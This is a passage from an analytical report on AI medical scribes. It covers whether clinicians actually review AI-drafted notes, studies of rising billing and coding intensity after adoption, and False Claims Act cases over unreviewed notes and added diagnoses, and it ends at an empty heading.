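Time in the note has similar problems, but a very short time can rule out reading during that session. At about 250 words a minute, a 500-word note takes two minutes to read, so a doctor who signs it three seconds after opening it cannot have read it then, although she might have read it earlier in another window or on her phone. A longer interval shows only that the note was on the screen. None of these studies reports how long clinicians had each draft open before signing, so even this rough test has not been done.

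UCSF has no technical way to check whether its physicians read their notes before signing them, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). About 70% of the university's physicians use an AI scribe. Robert Wachter, who chairs its department of medicine, doubts that he would read the fiftieth note with full attention after 49 perfect ones.

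In the same interview, Medical Economics' *Are AI scribes the first tech physicians actually like?* (2026), he said that doctors won't forget how to proofread but may stop doing it "very thoughtfully" as they come to trust the software.

Wachter also thinks that reviewing a draft takes less active thought than writing a note. While typing, he would sometimes realise that he had forgotten to ask the patient something. A doctor who reads a draft quickly may find nothing wrong with it because the missing question never comes to mind, and the logs would not show that anything was missed. The University of Edinburgh review that Medical Economics describes mentions anecdotal reports of clinicians who don't recognise their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit. Only 13 of the review's 27 articles were empirical studies, so it is unclear how common this is.

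## What billing data show after AI scribes arrive

Researchers can use claims based on signed notes to measure coding intensity, meaning the billing levels and number of diagnoses recorded for a given group of patients. Coding intensity should rise after AI scribes arrive if doctors sign drafts that overstate the care, but also if the drafts restore details that doctors used to leave out. Researchers have found a rise in several places, but their estimates of its size vary widely, and they can rarely separate the two causes using claims alone.

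### Slightly higher bills at UCSF

Holmgren and colleagues made the most careful estimate, a gain of 1.81 RVUs per physician per week at UCSF. They analysed 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these physicians, 698 adopted one of two commercial scribes and 867 did not. They compared the change in adopters' billing with the change in non-adopters' billing over the same weeks, adjusting for the patient's other illnesses, the length of the visit and whether the physician billed by time. Before adoption, billing in the two groups had moved in parallel, so an earlier trend among adopters probably doesn't explain the later gap.

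A gain of 1.81 RVUs a week adds up to 94.12 over 52 weeks. At about $32.34 per RVU, Medicare's rate for 2025, that is $3,044 a year, or about $2,700 for a physician who works 46 weeks. The plausible range for the weekly gain is 0.86 to 2.75 RVUs, or about $1,450 to $4,620 over 52 weeks. The low end would not cover a subscription at the $150 to $200 a month that ASPE cites. Private insurers generally pay more than Medicare, so the real revenue was probably somewhat higher.

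According to UCSF, RVUs rose by 5.8% and visits by 2.8%, so extra visits account for roughly half of the gain. Only the other half, a rise of about 3% in RVUs per visit, could involve upcoding. That rise is small, at 0.04 RVUs per visit. Counting only work RVUs, doctors could produce it by moving about one visit in 16 from level 3 to level 4. Holmgren says it remains unclear how much of the gain comes from extra services and how much from changes in coding.

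Insurers denied the same proportion of claims from both groups. *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, from the health care news publisher Becker's, quotes an editorial by two Stanford researchers who concluded that scribes can raise revenue "without compromising billing integrity". The denial rate is weak support for that conclusion because an insurer processing a routine claim usually sees the codes but not the note. A level 4 claim for a level 3 visit therefore looks like any other level 4 claim.

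UCSF did not require physicians to see more patients in return for the scribe, and the adopters were volunteers at a single institution. A gift from Ken and Kathy Hao funded part of the work.

Vendors and their customers report much larger gains. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a multihospital system that adopted Suki's scribe. For returning patients, level 4 visits rose by 7% and level 5 visits by 5%, and revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year. Dai and colleagues list an 11% rise in work RVUs that Abridge published for Riverside Health in Virginia, and a Texas Oncology study in which recorded diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. None of these figures comes with a stated comparison group, and vendors choose which customers to publicise. The five-centre study by Rotenstein and colleagues, which had one, found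 a gain of about $2,000 a year, much closer to UCSF's figure.

### Six health systems and a rule change

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, from the health analytics company Trilliant Health, reports a far bigger shift. Trilliant chose six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes and examined their outpatient claims from 2018 to 2024. The share of new-patient visits billed at level 4 or 5, which Trilliant counted as high intensity, rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points, reaching 80.0% at one system. For returning patients, the share rose by 7 to 12 points.

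Trilliant had no comparison group of systems without scribes, and its figures cover all the doctors in each system, whether or not they used one. Its study period also begins years before most of the use, since Trilliant says adoption of ambient scribes accelerated only in the last two years or so. The 2021 rule change, which let doctors reach level 4 with less documentation, with or without a scribe, also falls in the middle of the study period.

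Trilliant's earlier work suggests how much billing might have changed without scribes. In physicians' offices nationwide, the share of returning-patient visits billed at level 4 rose 6.5 points, from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. That is close to the low end of the range for the six systems, even though it leaves out level 5 and the final year. Much of the six systems' rise for returning patients would therefore probably have happened anyway. The rise for new patients is harder to dismiss, but interpreting it would require a matched group of systems.

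Trilliant also compared 2021 with 2024, which leaves out the immediate effect of the rule change. Among returning patients, the high-intensity share rose only slightly for ear diseases (33.1% to 35.0%) but rose from 46.6% to 62.9% for "factors influencing health status". That category covers reasons for a visit other than a current illness, such as check-ups and screening, but also includes follow-up after serious disease. These visits would be a good place to start checking charts.

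Thousands of doctors could each accept a slightly generous draft without any agreement between them. Their health systems face the same fee schedule and can buy the same few products, and Trilliant accepts that some vendors have promoted their tools as a way to maximise payment. Trilliant thinks fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would take a conspiracy among software companies or among physicians in unrelated health systems, but that requirement is too strict.

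### Rising codes before AI

Hospitals were billing for more severe illness long before language models could draft clinical notes. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that hospital stays coded with major complications became more common between 2012 and 2016 and payments rose, without a matching increase in how sick patients were. It also cites federal inspectors, who found that Medicare billing shifted steadily towards higher severity from 2014 to 2019 and judged many of the stays vulnerable to improper payment. Trilliant cites an estimate that inpatient upcoding across several states added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019, compared with earlier coding practices.

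Electronic records raised the same suspicion that software was increasing billing, since templates and copied text made it easy to fill a chart. Julia Adler-Milstein, who later worked on the UCSF study, and Ashish Jha tested it by comparing hospitals that had adopted electronic records with similar hospitals that had not. They reported in *Health Affairs* in 2014 that Medicare billing had risen at a comparable rate in both groups. If they had studied only the adopters, they might have attributed the rise to the software.

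### The Blue Cross estimates

The largest estimates of AI's cost come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover about one in three Americans. Its members pay hospital bills and negotiate rates with hospitals, so they benefit if the public believes that hospitals overcharge. They also have data on many more hospitals than academic researchers usually see.

Much of this work concerns hospital stays, for which payment depends on the recorded diagnoses. AI can add diagnoses when a scribe writes a fuller note, or when separate coding software searches notes and laboratory results for conditions that the hospital could bill. The Blue Cross analyses don't separate the two, so they are less direct evidence about scribes than the UCSF study.

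Wennberg and colleagues, working for the association's data partner, analysed claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for plans with about 62 million members. They counted a stay as complex if the hospital had recorded a complication or other condition that raised the payment. The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the 10% of hospitals where complex stays grew fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the other hospitals.

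The researchers grouped the hospitals by growth rather than by AI use, so a fast-growing group would appear whatever the cause. The timing also only partly fits AI adoption. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022 to 2023 as the period before significant adoption, but by the last quarter of 2023 the fast-growing hospitals had already reached 54.2%, completing more than half of their rise.

The team estimated the cost by comparing actual spending with what it would have been if the share of complex stays had remained at its starting level. Inpatient costs per member rose 9% between 2023 and 2024, and the team attributes about a fifth of that rise, or just under two percentage points, to coding. This calculation treats every additional complex stay as a change in coding, including those of patients who really were sicker.

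In March 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* reported that about $2.3 billion in national spending "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding, made up of $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending. The association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* explains how its analysts made the link. They reviewed hospitals where the hospital or a vendor had publicly disclosed the use of AI. At one of these hospitals, a measure of patients' complexity rose by 6.7% after the announcement, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in the state. The analysts then found that some other hospitals nationwide followed the same patterns. If the estimate includes those hospitals, the reasoning is partly circular, because rising codes would be the only evidence that they used AI.

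### Anaemia in new mothers

The association's most detailed evidence concerns acute posthemorrhagic anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding. Doctors often treat serious cases after childbirth with a blood transfusion, which appears on the claim. Wennberg and colleagues looked at hospitals where the share of maternity stays with this diagnosis had grown by more than 30%. In these hospitals, the share rose from 4.0% to 12.3% in three years, while the share with a transfusion rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the remaining hospitals, the diagnosis rose from 7.9% to 8.2% of stays, and transfusions stayed at 1.1%.

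The gap between extra diagnoses and extra transfusions is smaller than it first looks, because doctors can treat milder anaemia with iron. The other hospitals gave only about one transfusion for every seven anaemia diagnoses. At that rate, 8.3 points of extra diagnoses would have brought about 1.1 points of extra transfusions, but the fast-growing hospitals had only 0.4. Some of the new diagnoses may be mild cases that these hospitals used to leave out, since they started by recording anaemia half as often as the others. Correcting that omission would have brought them level, but they finished 50% higher. That is harder to explain without upcoding, unless the other hospitals still under-code or treat different patients.

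One Blue Cross plan checked charts at a hospital system that was among the largest outliers in the country. The share of that system's maternity stays with the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Working with the plan's own obstetrician, the auditors found that fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of maternity stays had a valid diagnosis in 2024. Correcting earlier under-coding could then explain up to about two points of the 21-point rise, and the rest would be upcoding.

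The audit is strong evidence about that system, but it can't show how common the problem is, because the plan picked an extreme case. Wennberg and colleagues also don't say how many charts the auditors read or whether the system used AI. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* describes a similar pattern, in which costs for a blood problem in new mothers rose by more than $2.6 million between 2021 and 2024 while the expected treatments stayed roughly flat. That comparison also starts before most hospitals had generative AI.

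In September 2026, the association published a new estimate of $942 million in added costs between 2023 and 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), about 70% of it came from secondary diagnoses, the conditions a hospital records besides the main reason for the stay, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery. The association notes that such a diagnosis may rest on a single laboratory value, which software can easily find. Coding rules don't let a hospital bill for an abnormal result alone, so a clinician has to record the condition. A claim doesn't show whether the clinician considered the software's suggestion or simply accepted it.

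The association's staff have made more cautious claims than the one in its headline. Luke Chalker, its head of data science, told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI is "playing a role". Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, said that "there may be an element of correct coding there", although she thinks upcoding is more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). The $942 million is therefore better read as the cost of more complex coding than as the cost of AI. It covers some of the same years as the $663 million in the March estimate, so the two should not be added.

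### What hospitals and billing companies reply

The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) argues that hospitals bill for sicker patients because their patients are sicker, as the population ages, chronic disease becomes more common, and simpler cases move to outpatient clinics. It cites a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are. But the index averages the payment weights of the diagnosis groups that hospitals bill under, so heavier coding also raises it.

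Ageing could explain a gradual rise across most hospitals. It is a poor explanation for a 13-point rise in a tenth of them over three years, unless those hospitals' patients changed much faster than everyone else's. The association also says that hospitals audit their coding and that "human validation remains essential". That assurance depends on the quality of the checking, which neither side has measured. The association adds that insurers inflate diagnoses themselves, which may be true but doesn't make hospitals' codes any more accurate.

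Companies that sell billing software say it corrects years of under-documentation, and they blame the billing system rather than AI, according to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. HFMA (2026), an association of health care finance professionals, reports the same argument from an expert on the hospitals' side. Trilliant suggests that some doctors also under-coded in the past because they feared the False Claims Act. A scribe that records the evidence for level 4 would make such a doctor more willing to bill it. But Vanessa Moldovan of Magical, a company that automates health care administration, told CNBC that she opposes fully autonomous coding and that "we're in danger of trusting it too much".

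Some of the new diagnoses may not fit neatly into either correction or upcoding. Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many are legitimate, but that some "clinically just don't really matter and don't influence the patient's care". For example, if a patient's blood count dips slightly after surgery and recovers without treatment, a diagnosis of mild anaemia may be accurate, and the hospital may be paid more for it despite spending nothing extra on her.

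The Peterson Health Technology Institute reached a similar view after a workshop in January 2026 with health systems, insurers, software companies, investors and federal agencies. It reported that AI is increasing billing intensity and inflating medical spending. Insurers at the workshop described an immediate rise when hospitals switched the tools on. The institute also relies on the March analysis from Blue Cross, so its conclusion adds little independent evidence about the size of the rise. Its report makes clear that spending can rise even when every code is accurate. If doctors used to bill many level 4 visits as level 3, correcting the codes without changing the fees makes the same care cost more. One insurer at the workshop said that its members really are sicker and that AI is helping to record this.

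### Telling upcoding from corrected under-coding

Claims data allow a rough test of whether scribes only correct under-coding. If they do, the doctors and hospitals that used to record least should gain most, and the rise should stop once the codes match the care, whereas upcoding could push it further. The fast-growing hospitals in the Blue Cross data do not fit this pattern, because they passed the others and kept rising. In the UCSF results, the gap in RVUs widened over the year after adoption. This could mean that upcoding gradually increased, but physicians may also have used the scribe more as they got used to it. The estimates for the later weeks are also less certain because fewer physicians had reached them.

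Checking whether treatment matches the diagnosis requires only claims, so it is easy to do for millions of patients. It works best where nearly every real case needs the same treatment. For example, three women's claims might all list anaemia after childbirth. The first bled heavily and had a transfusion. The second had a moderate drop in her blood count, took iron and came back for another test. The third had one low reading that software picked up and nobody acted on. A search for transfusions would identify the first woman, but it would not distinguish the second, who was properly diagnosed, from the third, whose diagnosis is doubtful.

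*Changes in psychiatric documentation and treatment in primary care* applies a similar check to office care, using notes from more than 20,000 annual visits, about 5,000 of which were documented with an AI scribe. The AI notes recorded more psychiatric symptoms than notes by human scribes or by clinicians alone, but those visits were less likely to lead to treatment for depression. The notes alone can't show whether the AI scribes recorded passing remarks that a doctor would rightly have ignored or real symptoms that the doctor missed, perhaps because she didn't read the note closely.

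Having an independent coder review the charts again would distinguish the second woman's case from the third's. The coder assigns a level or diagnosis from the record without knowing what the hospital billed or whether it used AI. This blinding matters because chart auditors usually work for one side of the dispute. For an office visit, the coder can catch a level 4 bill when the note supports only level 3, but would miss an invented entry, such as the unopened kidney results in the earlier example.

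Dai and colleagues propose catching such entries with random audits that compare the recording of a visit with the signed note. To measure under-coding, auditors would also need recordings of visits where doctors wrote their own notes. Suppose doctors billed 100 such visits at level 3, and a careful listener found that 20 qualified for level 4. After the scribe arrives, correcting under-coding could move at most 20 of every 100 similar visits to level 4, so if 35 moved, at least 15 would be upcoded.

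Recordings are also incomplete. A doctor may listen to a patient's heart without mentioning it, or review test results before the patient comes in, so an auditor relying on the recording could wrongly conclude that she did neither. Auditors would need to check the record system's log for opened results and perhaps ask the patient about the examination. Some systems keep recordings only briefly, so auditors would have to work quickly, and others don't keep them at all.

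None of the billing studies made this comparison. The Blue Cross plan's audit came closest, but it covered hospital diagnoses at one system rather than office visits written up by a scribe. For office visits, the evidence supports a modest rise in billing per visit but doesn't yet show how much of that rise is upcoding.

### Why claims can't show who read the note

Even a perfect audit of the billing codes would not show whether the doctor had read the draft, because she can sign a correct note without reading it or knowingly leave an error in.

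Careful review of an AI-drafted note may lower the payment, if the doctor deletes an unsupported diagnosis, or raise it, if the doctor notices a missing condition. I.M. Matters (2025), a magazine for internists, reports that clinicians' financial productivity improved at a Massachusetts health system where AI drafted the notes and a human virtual scribe reviewed and finalised them. So revenue can rise even when a second person checks every draft.

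Claims data could help if researchers compared doctors under different contracts. If pay per work RVU encourages rubber-stamping, coding intensity should rise more among doctors paid that way than among salaried colleagues with the same software. Such a gap would suggest this effect but not prove it, because doctors with RVU bonuses also have more reason to correct honest under-coding. The UCSF, Trilliant and Blue Cross studies don't make this comparison.

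Researchers at the University of Minnesota are running a larger study of Medicare claims from across the country. They will compare clinicians at health systems before and after those systems adopt scribes, according to *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence* (McDill, 2026). They plan to separate the effect of extra visits on spending from the effect of more intensive coding, which the national Blue Cross estimates don't do. The NIHCM Foundation, a health care nonprofit, is funding the work, which the team expected to finish in December 2026. Because many clinicians in an adopting system don't use the scribe, comparing whole systems may understate its effect on those who do. The study can measure the rise in coding intensity more reliably, but it can't show whether the notes were accurate because claims record only what clinicians billed.

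## False Claims Act cases about notes nobody properly reviewed

A claim form doesn't show whether anyone read the note behind it, but investigators can demand a clinic's computer records and question its staff. The US government does this mainly under the False Claims Act, which brought in a record $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, including $5.7 billion from health care, according to Medical Economics' *False Claims Act recoveries hit a record $6.8 billion in 2025* (2026). A few health care cases concern reports, notes or diagnoses that went out under the name of a doctor who had not properly reviewed them.

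### What the signer has to know

The government must prove that a claim was false, that the falsehood mattered to payment and that the defendant acted knowingly. Under the Act, people act knowingly if they know the information is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard whether it is true. The government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud, but honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness don't count. In 2023 the Supreme Court held, in a case about the prices SuperValu's pharmacies reported, that courts should look at what the defendant actually believed. On this view, a person is reckless if they are aware of a serious and unjustified risk that a claim is false and submit it anyway.

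A doctor who has corrected several invented heart examinations in her AI drafts, and then starts signing thirty notes a day without opening them, is aware of the risk. A colleague who reads every draft and misses one invented sentence has only made a mistake. The case is harder when a doctor stopped reading because months of drafts were clean. She could argue that she believed the notes were accurate, and her argument would be more convincing the better the software was. The Act is therefore hardest to apply when the software is good, which is also when the economic theory predicts that doctors will read the least.

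If a doctor attests to reviewing a note without reading it, the attestation is false, but if the note is accurate, Medicare has paid the right amount for the visit. The government would have to show that the missing review mattered to payment, and would struggle to show any loss. In practice, the Act is more useful against rubber-stamping when the unread document leads to a wrong bill.

A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, though a court can reduce this to double in some circumstances. The defendant also owes a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 for each false claim, according to *Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. These penalties normally rise with inflation each year, but agencies are still using the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown prevented the collection of the October 2025 price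 data, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery, usually between 15% and 30%. *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, describes the procedure. The whistleblower files the suit under seal, and the government has 60 days, which a court can extend, to investigate and decide whether to take over. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone, though the government can still step in later and ask the court to dismiss the case.

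### What a false $40 puts at risk

Suppose a practice bills a visit at too high a level and collects $40 more than it should. It keeps the $40 if nobody notices, but if the government proves the claim false, it owes $120 in triple damages and at least $14,308 in penalties, for a total of at least $14,428.

If a practice overstates a claim by *g*, faces a penalty *F* and has a chance *p* of being caught, it gains *g* − *p*(3*g* + *F*) on average. Overstating therefore pays only if *p* is below *g*/(3*g* + *F*). For a $40 overstatement and the lowest penalty, this threshold is 0.28%, or about one chance in 360. With the highest penalty, it is 0.14%. A practice that expected to be caught on one false claim in 300 would lose money by padding its visits.

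The fixed penalty matters less as the overpayment grows. A false diagnosis that brings a Medicare Advantage plan an extra $2,000 is profitable if the chance of being caught is below about 10%. For very large overstatements, that threshold rises toward 33%. The Act should therefore deter inflated visit levels more strongly than inflated diagnoses.

A doctor who signs unread drafts isn't deciding to overstate anything, so the calculation is different for her. In the earlier example, reading a draft took two minutes and cost the doctor $6. Suppose that 1% of drafts contain a false entry that adds $40 to the bill, and that she keeps the whole fee. By not reading, she saves $6 a note and collects an average of 40 cents a note that she isn't owed. Her expected liability under the Act exceeds that $6.40 only if the chance of being caught on each false claim is above 4.4%, which is 16 times the threshold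 for deliberate padding. Even this assumes that a court would call her failure to read reckless.

### A radiologist who signed reports without opening the images

The clearest evidence of doctors signing reports without review comes from a criminal case that predates AI drafting. R. P. Reddy, an Atlanta radiologist, ran a company that interpreted X-rays and other scans remotely for hospitals without full-time radiologists. The Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011) describes trial evidence that he signed more than 70,000 reports in eight months of 2007 and 2008, or nearly 290 a day, while computer records showed that he had viewed images fewer than 5,900 times. He could therefore have looked at the scans for at most about one report in twelve.

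Assistants who weren't qualified to interpret images had looked at most of the scans and written the reports. Sometimes Reddy signed the reports himself, which formally made them his, but he hadn't reviewed the images. At other times he told employees to sign with his password, and they did so dozens of times while he was on planes without internet access. He had neither written nor adopted those reports.

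A court convicted him of health care fraud, wire fraud, mail fraud and obstruction, sentenced him to four and a half years in prison and ordered him to repay $919,000. Money is enough to explain the arrangement, since the hospitals were paying for a radiologist's opinion and he could hire assistants for a fraction of what another radiologist would have cost. AI software that drafts reports would cost even less than the assistants.

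Reddy's case resembles that of a radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report without opening the scan, since neither signer knows anything about the patient apart from the draft. It is less like that of a family doctor who signs an unread AI note, because she examined the patient and may remember enough to vouch for most of it.

### Software that wrote the doctor's observations

Vohra Wound Physicians treats wounds in nursing homes, often by debridement, the removal of dead tissue. Medicare pays doctors more for cutting the tissue out surgically than for removing it by simpler means. In April 2025 the government sued the company and its owner, Ameet Vohra, and in November the company and Vohra agreed to pay $45 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*.

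According to the complaint, which Physicians Practice's *Recent False Claims Act settlement highlights emerging area of risk* (2025) quotes at length, the record software offered doctors a single option, "debridement", until April 2023 and billed every debridement as the expensive surgical kind. It also added stock sentences to the chart without any input from the doctor, such as a statement that the doctor had used "clean surgical technique". These sentences read like a doctor's observations of a particular patient. The government alleged that they were meant to support the bill in an audit.

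The allegations also involved pay and pressure. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Files False Claims Act Complaint Against Vohra Wound Physicians*, the company set targets for the number of debridements based only on revenue goals, and rewarded and promoted doctors who met them. If a doctor recorded any dead tissue, the software wouldn't let the doctor finish the note without documenting a debridement or choosing one of a few permitted reasons for not doing one. Managers tracked how often doctors used those reasons and retrained doctors who used them too much.

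A normal heart examination invented by an AI scribe would look much the same to a Medicare auditor as the text Vohra inserted. But the government alleged that Vohra chose its text to justify a higher bill, whereas nobody chooses an AI scribe's chance error. Rachel Rose, the lawyer who wrote the Physicians Practice article, expects the case to matter for AI because a company can also manipulate an algorithm. That seems right for a clinic that tunes its scribe to produce billable findings, but it is much less clear for a doctor who fails to delete one false sentence.

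The government never had to prove these claims at trial. The Department of Justice describes them as allegations only, with no determination of liability, and says the same of its settlement with Kaiser Permanente. A settlement shows what the government believed and what a company would pay to end the case, but companies also settle claims they might have defeated, because trials are slow and expensive.

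### Diagnoses added after the visit

The largest settlements concern risk adjustment, under which Medicare pays Medicare Advantage plans more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which runs health plans and medical groups, agreed to pay $556 million over diagnoses recorded between 2009 and 2018. A diagnosis counts toward payment only if a face-to-face visit supports it, and for outpatients it must also have affected care at that visit.

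According to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it hadn't yet submitted. It then sent doctors "queries" urging them to add those diagnoses to the records of past visits, often months and sometimes more than a year after the visit. Many of the diagnoses allegedly had nothing to do with the visit. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case for $556 Million* reports the government's estimate of nearly 500,000 added diagnoses and about $1 billion in unsupported payments.

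The government also alleged that Kaiser set diagnosis goals for individual doctors, singled out those who fell short and tied bonuses to the goals. Of these cases, this one comes closest to an allegation that pay led doctors to sign things they hadn't considered. Kaiser's own doctors had warned that the additions were false claims, so some evidently reviewed what they were asked to sign and objected. Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing. It said the dispute was about how to interpret Medicare's billing requirements, according to KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*.

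In another case, an insurer appears to have checked records mainly for changes that would increase its payments. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a national insurer that agreed in March 2026 to pay $117.7 million. The government alleged that the insurer reviewed patients' charts to find extra diagnoses to submit but didn't withdraw existing ones that the same reviews showed were unsupported. Athey and colleagues' model predicts the same one-sided checking of AI drafts.

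The Villages Health System case is better evidence because the company doesn't dispute the main facts, although it admits no liability. The company, which ran clinics in a Florida retirement community, settled for $541.5 million in August 2026. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* describes how the extra diagnoses got into the records. Outside consultants told the company in 2016 and 2019 that it was under-coding, and a large insurer helped pay for one of them. The company considered this advice when it set parts of staff pay.

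From April 2020 to August 2024, employees added diagnoses to the records of past visits, sometimes more than a year later. They sometimes added sentences describing how a clinician had assessed or treated the condition. The treating clinician then accepted or rejected the changes. If that clinician had left the company, a medical director or another clinician who hadn't treated the patient decided instead. In campaigns called "Sprints", employees suggested a particular diagnosis only to clinicians who had already indicated they were willing to record it.

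A clinician had therefore approved every amendment before it entered the record, but the government still called the resulting codes improper. It objected that the treating clinician hadn't started the changes, that some came too late, and that some were approved only by someone who had never treated the patient. It also relied on the company's own consultant, who checked the records of 100 randomly chosen patients for each of four years. The consultant found that 28.6% of diagnoses lacked enough clinical support in 2020, 35.4% in 2021, 41.5% in 2022 and 50.7% in 2024.

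Those shares don't measure how often clinicians approved something false. The samples covered all the patients' diagnoses that affected payment, not just the added ones, and the consultant refused to count any amendment made more than 90 days after a visit, even if medically correct. But the consultant's examples include plain errors. Some patients were diagnosed with morbid obesity although their recorded body-mass index was below 35. Others were diagnosed with defective platelets because they took aspirin or a blood thinner, though they had no sign of a bleeding disorder.

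A clinician could have caught the obesity errors by checking one number in the chart. Some clinicians may have approved the changes without looking, and others may have looked and approved them anyway. We can't tell which from the agreement, because it doesn't include how many suggestions clinicians rejected or how long they spent on each.

### What defendants end up paying

The $40 sum is based on the full penalty for every claim, but settlements are far smaller. If each of Kaiser's 500,000 added diagnoses had counted as one false claim, the lowest penalties alone would have exceeded $7 billion. Kaiser paid $556 million, or 56 cents for each dollar the government said Kaiser had wrongly received. If the government's estimate was right, the additions would have been profitable even after the settlement. But Kaiser disputed the allegations, and part of the discount reflects the chance that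 the government would have lost at trial.

The Villages agreed to pay more. Its consultant estimated that the company had received $361 million for unsupported diagnoses and that the insurers had received $416 million from Medicare, so the settlement is 1.5 times the company's gain. At that rate, overstating diagnoses is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is above two in three. The company will lose less than the settlement amount because it filed for bankruptcy in July 2025, so the government will share its remaining assets with other creditors. Money that insurers return to Medicare will also reduce the debt. WilmerHale's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Providers* (2026) notes that companies in two of three recent settlements of this kind, including this one, received credit for reporting themselves and cooperating.

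For small overpayments, almost all the deterrence comes from the penalty per claim. Without it, a practice that repaid double what it took would profit on average if its chance of being caught was below 50%. Under the full law, with a $14,308 penalty on a $40 overpayment, that threshold falls to 0.28%. The penalty is 358 times the overpayment, and defendants can challenge large penalties as unconstitutionally excessive. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, is making that challenge in its appeal against a $1.64 billion judgment, the largest ever to follow a jury verdict under the Act.

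Some consequences don't depend on the size of the payment. Vohra must pay for an independent organisation to review its claims and software under a five-year agreement with federal inspectors. Gibson Dunn describes a settlement in which an operator of psychiatric hospitals accepted a ten-year exclusion from all federal health programmes. Exclusion would close most medical practices, so an owner might check notes carefully even if an investigation seemed very unlikely.

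An employed doctor who signs unread notes has less to fear, because her employer usually pays the settlement and she can reasonably expect investigators to look at the employer first. If she has a work-RVU bonus, at $50 per work RVU she earns $31 more for a level 4 visit than for a level 3. The government can still pursue individuals, and it kept that right in the Villages agreement. It also made Ameet Vohra personally a party to his company's settlement, but he owned the company.

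Someone also has to prove the case. Three whistleblowers accused a Texas surgery practice, Peripheral Vascular Associates, of billing Medicare for ultrasound services it hadn't performed. They won a judgment of nearly $29 million, but an appeals court reversed it, and the parties settled in April 2026 on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Surgery Practice Resolves False Medicare Bills Lawsuit* (2026).

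In one case, a whistleblower alleged that doctors at a rehabilitation hospital approved admissions on the word of sales representatives instead of using their own clinical judgment. A&O Shearman's *Fifth Circuit Judge Renews Scrutiny Of FCA’s Qui Tam Constitutionality* (2025) reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2025. Federal rules require people who allege fraud to describe it in detail, which is hard for an employee who suspects that a colleague doesn't read what he signs but can't see his screen.

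The published cases are also a poor guide to how common the problem is, because they include only the schemes that someone found. Kaiser allegedly used written goals, mass queries and internal audits, all of which leave documents, while a doctor who stops reading her drafts leaves almost none.

### Logs and overrides as proof

Computer records were powerful evidence against Reddy because a radiologist can't interpret an image that he hasn't opened. A log for an AI-drafted note is less conclusive. If a doctor signed the note seconds after first opening it, the log could show that the attestation of review was false, but a longer interval proves very little about whether the doctor reviewed it.

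The people who keep logs can also falsify them. When investigators demanded the records of who had opened which images, Reddy told employees to destroy them and fabricate new ones showing that he had opened the images. Prosecutors learned of this from witnesses. A log stored by an outside software company would be harder for a clinic to falsify.

Records of when doctors override the software may also be evidence. In the Vohra complaint, the government cited the tracking of "Reasons for No Debridement" as a sign that managers were discouraging doctors from disagreeing with the program. Similar records exist wherever software suggests a diagnosis and a clinician accepts or declines it. If a doctor accepted 2,000 suggestions in a row, including some that the chart plainly contradicted, a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless. A high acceptance rate alone would not prove recklessness,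 since the suggestions might have been good.

In cases about time, investigators can compare the bill with what was physically possible. Gibson Dunn lists a physical therapy company that agreed to pay nearly $5 million after billing for more units of therapy than its time with patients supported. It also lists an opioid treatment provider whose counsellors allegedly had too many patients to give the required counselling. The government alleged that the provider had altered and backdated records to hide the shortfall.

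Clinics that audit their own notes also create evidence. The psychiatric hospital operator that accepted exclusion had kept Medicare payments after its own consultants identified them as overpayments, and the government treated this as a violation. So a clinic that samples its AI notes and finds inflated visits has to repay the excess. This might discourage some clinics from auditing, but a clinic that avoids an audit because it suspects a problem may meet the Act's definition of deliberate ignorance.

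### No case about an AI scribe yet

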